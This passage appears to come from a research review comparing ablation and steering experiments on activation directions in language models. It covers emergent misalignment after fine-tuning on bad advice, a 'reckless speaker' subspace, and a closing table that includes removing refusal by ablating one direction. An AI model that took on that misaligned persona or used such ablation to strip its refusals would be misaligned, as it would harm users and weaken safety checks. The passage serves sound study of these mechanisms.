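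Large variations common to many activations can also inflate cosines. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by rescaling the activations so that they varied equally in every direction. The cosine between the directions for financial advice and extreme sports then fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The strongest remaining overlap, 0.27, was between insecure code and medical advice. Li and colleagues found almost no overlap for that pair, but they used a different model and ordinary cosines.

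### Removing a subspace during fine-tuning

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the test closest to the spectral methods used for refusal. Nadaf looked for a subspace in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Only the description changed, so it caused any differences in the model's activations on the response. Nadaf stacked these differences and took the top four singular vectors for each of four subjects, including code and medicine.

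The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with about 0.0008 (4/5,120) for random subspaces. This suggests that the model already had a shared way of representing reckless speakers.

Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad examples. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model generated answers, reduced the misbehaviour by 36%, whereas removing the random subspace increased it by 1.6%. The subspace therefore seems much more necessary for learning the behaviour through this fine-tuning than for producing it afterwards.

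The zero may have arisen because the ablation prevented the model from learning the bad examples at all, in which case no broad misbehaviour would be expected. The fine-tuned model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it had been trained to give, and its score for this fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf points out that both scores come from the same judgements of alignment, so they can't be used to tell whether the model failed to learn the examples. Asking the model to imitate a bad adviser would help to show whether it had lost the ability to portray one or only the tendency to act as one.

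The effect also depends on how researchers suppress the direction. Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model away from its misalignment direction during fine-tuning, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. With random vectors of the same length, the rate was 16–19%. They suggest that the model learned to compensate for the steering. Suppose training would normally produce a component of 5 along the direction. If researchers subtract 4 at every step, the model might learn to produce 9 to reach the same total. If they remove the component completely, the model can't restore it by producing more, which may be why Nadaf found the opposite effect.

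### Which results have a matched control

Ablation usually left much of these other behaviours in place, so refusal looks unusually dependent on one direction. Part of the difference may come from the experiments. Refused and harmless requests are easy to collect in large numbers, but Aamir and Bin Adil could use at most 84 questions per model, so their directions may be less accurate.

Ablating a random subspace or direction of the same dimension did not reproduce Nadaf's results, the result of Drake and Eberstadt's main ablation, or the reduction in clarifying questions that Jalal-Kamali found. This test is easy to pass in wide models, where a few random dimensions contain very little of an activation. No random control was shown to remove as much of the activation as the ablation it was compared with.

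Drake and Eberstadt's result seems most likely to hold up under that harder test, because removing another misalignment direction didn't have the same effect. Nadaf's result during fine-tuning is less certain, since removing any four heavily used dimensions might interfere with learning. The drop in flips is small enough that general disruption could explain it, and the Olmo result needs a random control to be interpretable. The random controls for political refusal ran on too few refusals to settle the question.

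| Behaviour and study | Model | Effect of intervention | Effect of control | Random subspace of equal dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests, Arditi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Refusals 95% → 1% | None | Not tested |
| Asking clarifying questions, Jalal-Kamali | Llama 3.3 70B | 21 → 9 and 23 → 5 of 50 | Random direction: 19 and 23 of 50 | Passed, one draw per test |
| Giving in to pushback, Aamir and Bin Adil | Qwen2.5 7B | Flips 17.8% → 13.0% | Rejected direction in Qwen2.5 1.5B: 2.1 points fewer | Not tested |
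| Political refusal, Frank | Qwen3-8B | About 4 fewer refusals of 72 prompts | Sentiment, formality or random direction: change of 2 at most | Tested, inconclusive |
| Declining to answer, Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Fewer abstentions after steering | Random vectors: no clear change | Not tested by ablation |
| Emergent misalignment, Li and colleagues | Olmo-3.1-32B | 4.5% → 1.3% | Insecure-code direction: 15.3% | Not tested |
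| Emergent misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B | 21.4% → 9.8% | Random direction: about 22% | Passed |
| Emergent misalignment, removal after fine-tuning, Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B | 36% reduction | Random subspace: 1.6% increase | Passed, one draw |
| Emergent misalignment, removal during fine-tuning, Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B | 27.7% → 0.0% | Random subspace: 27.5% | Passed, one draw |
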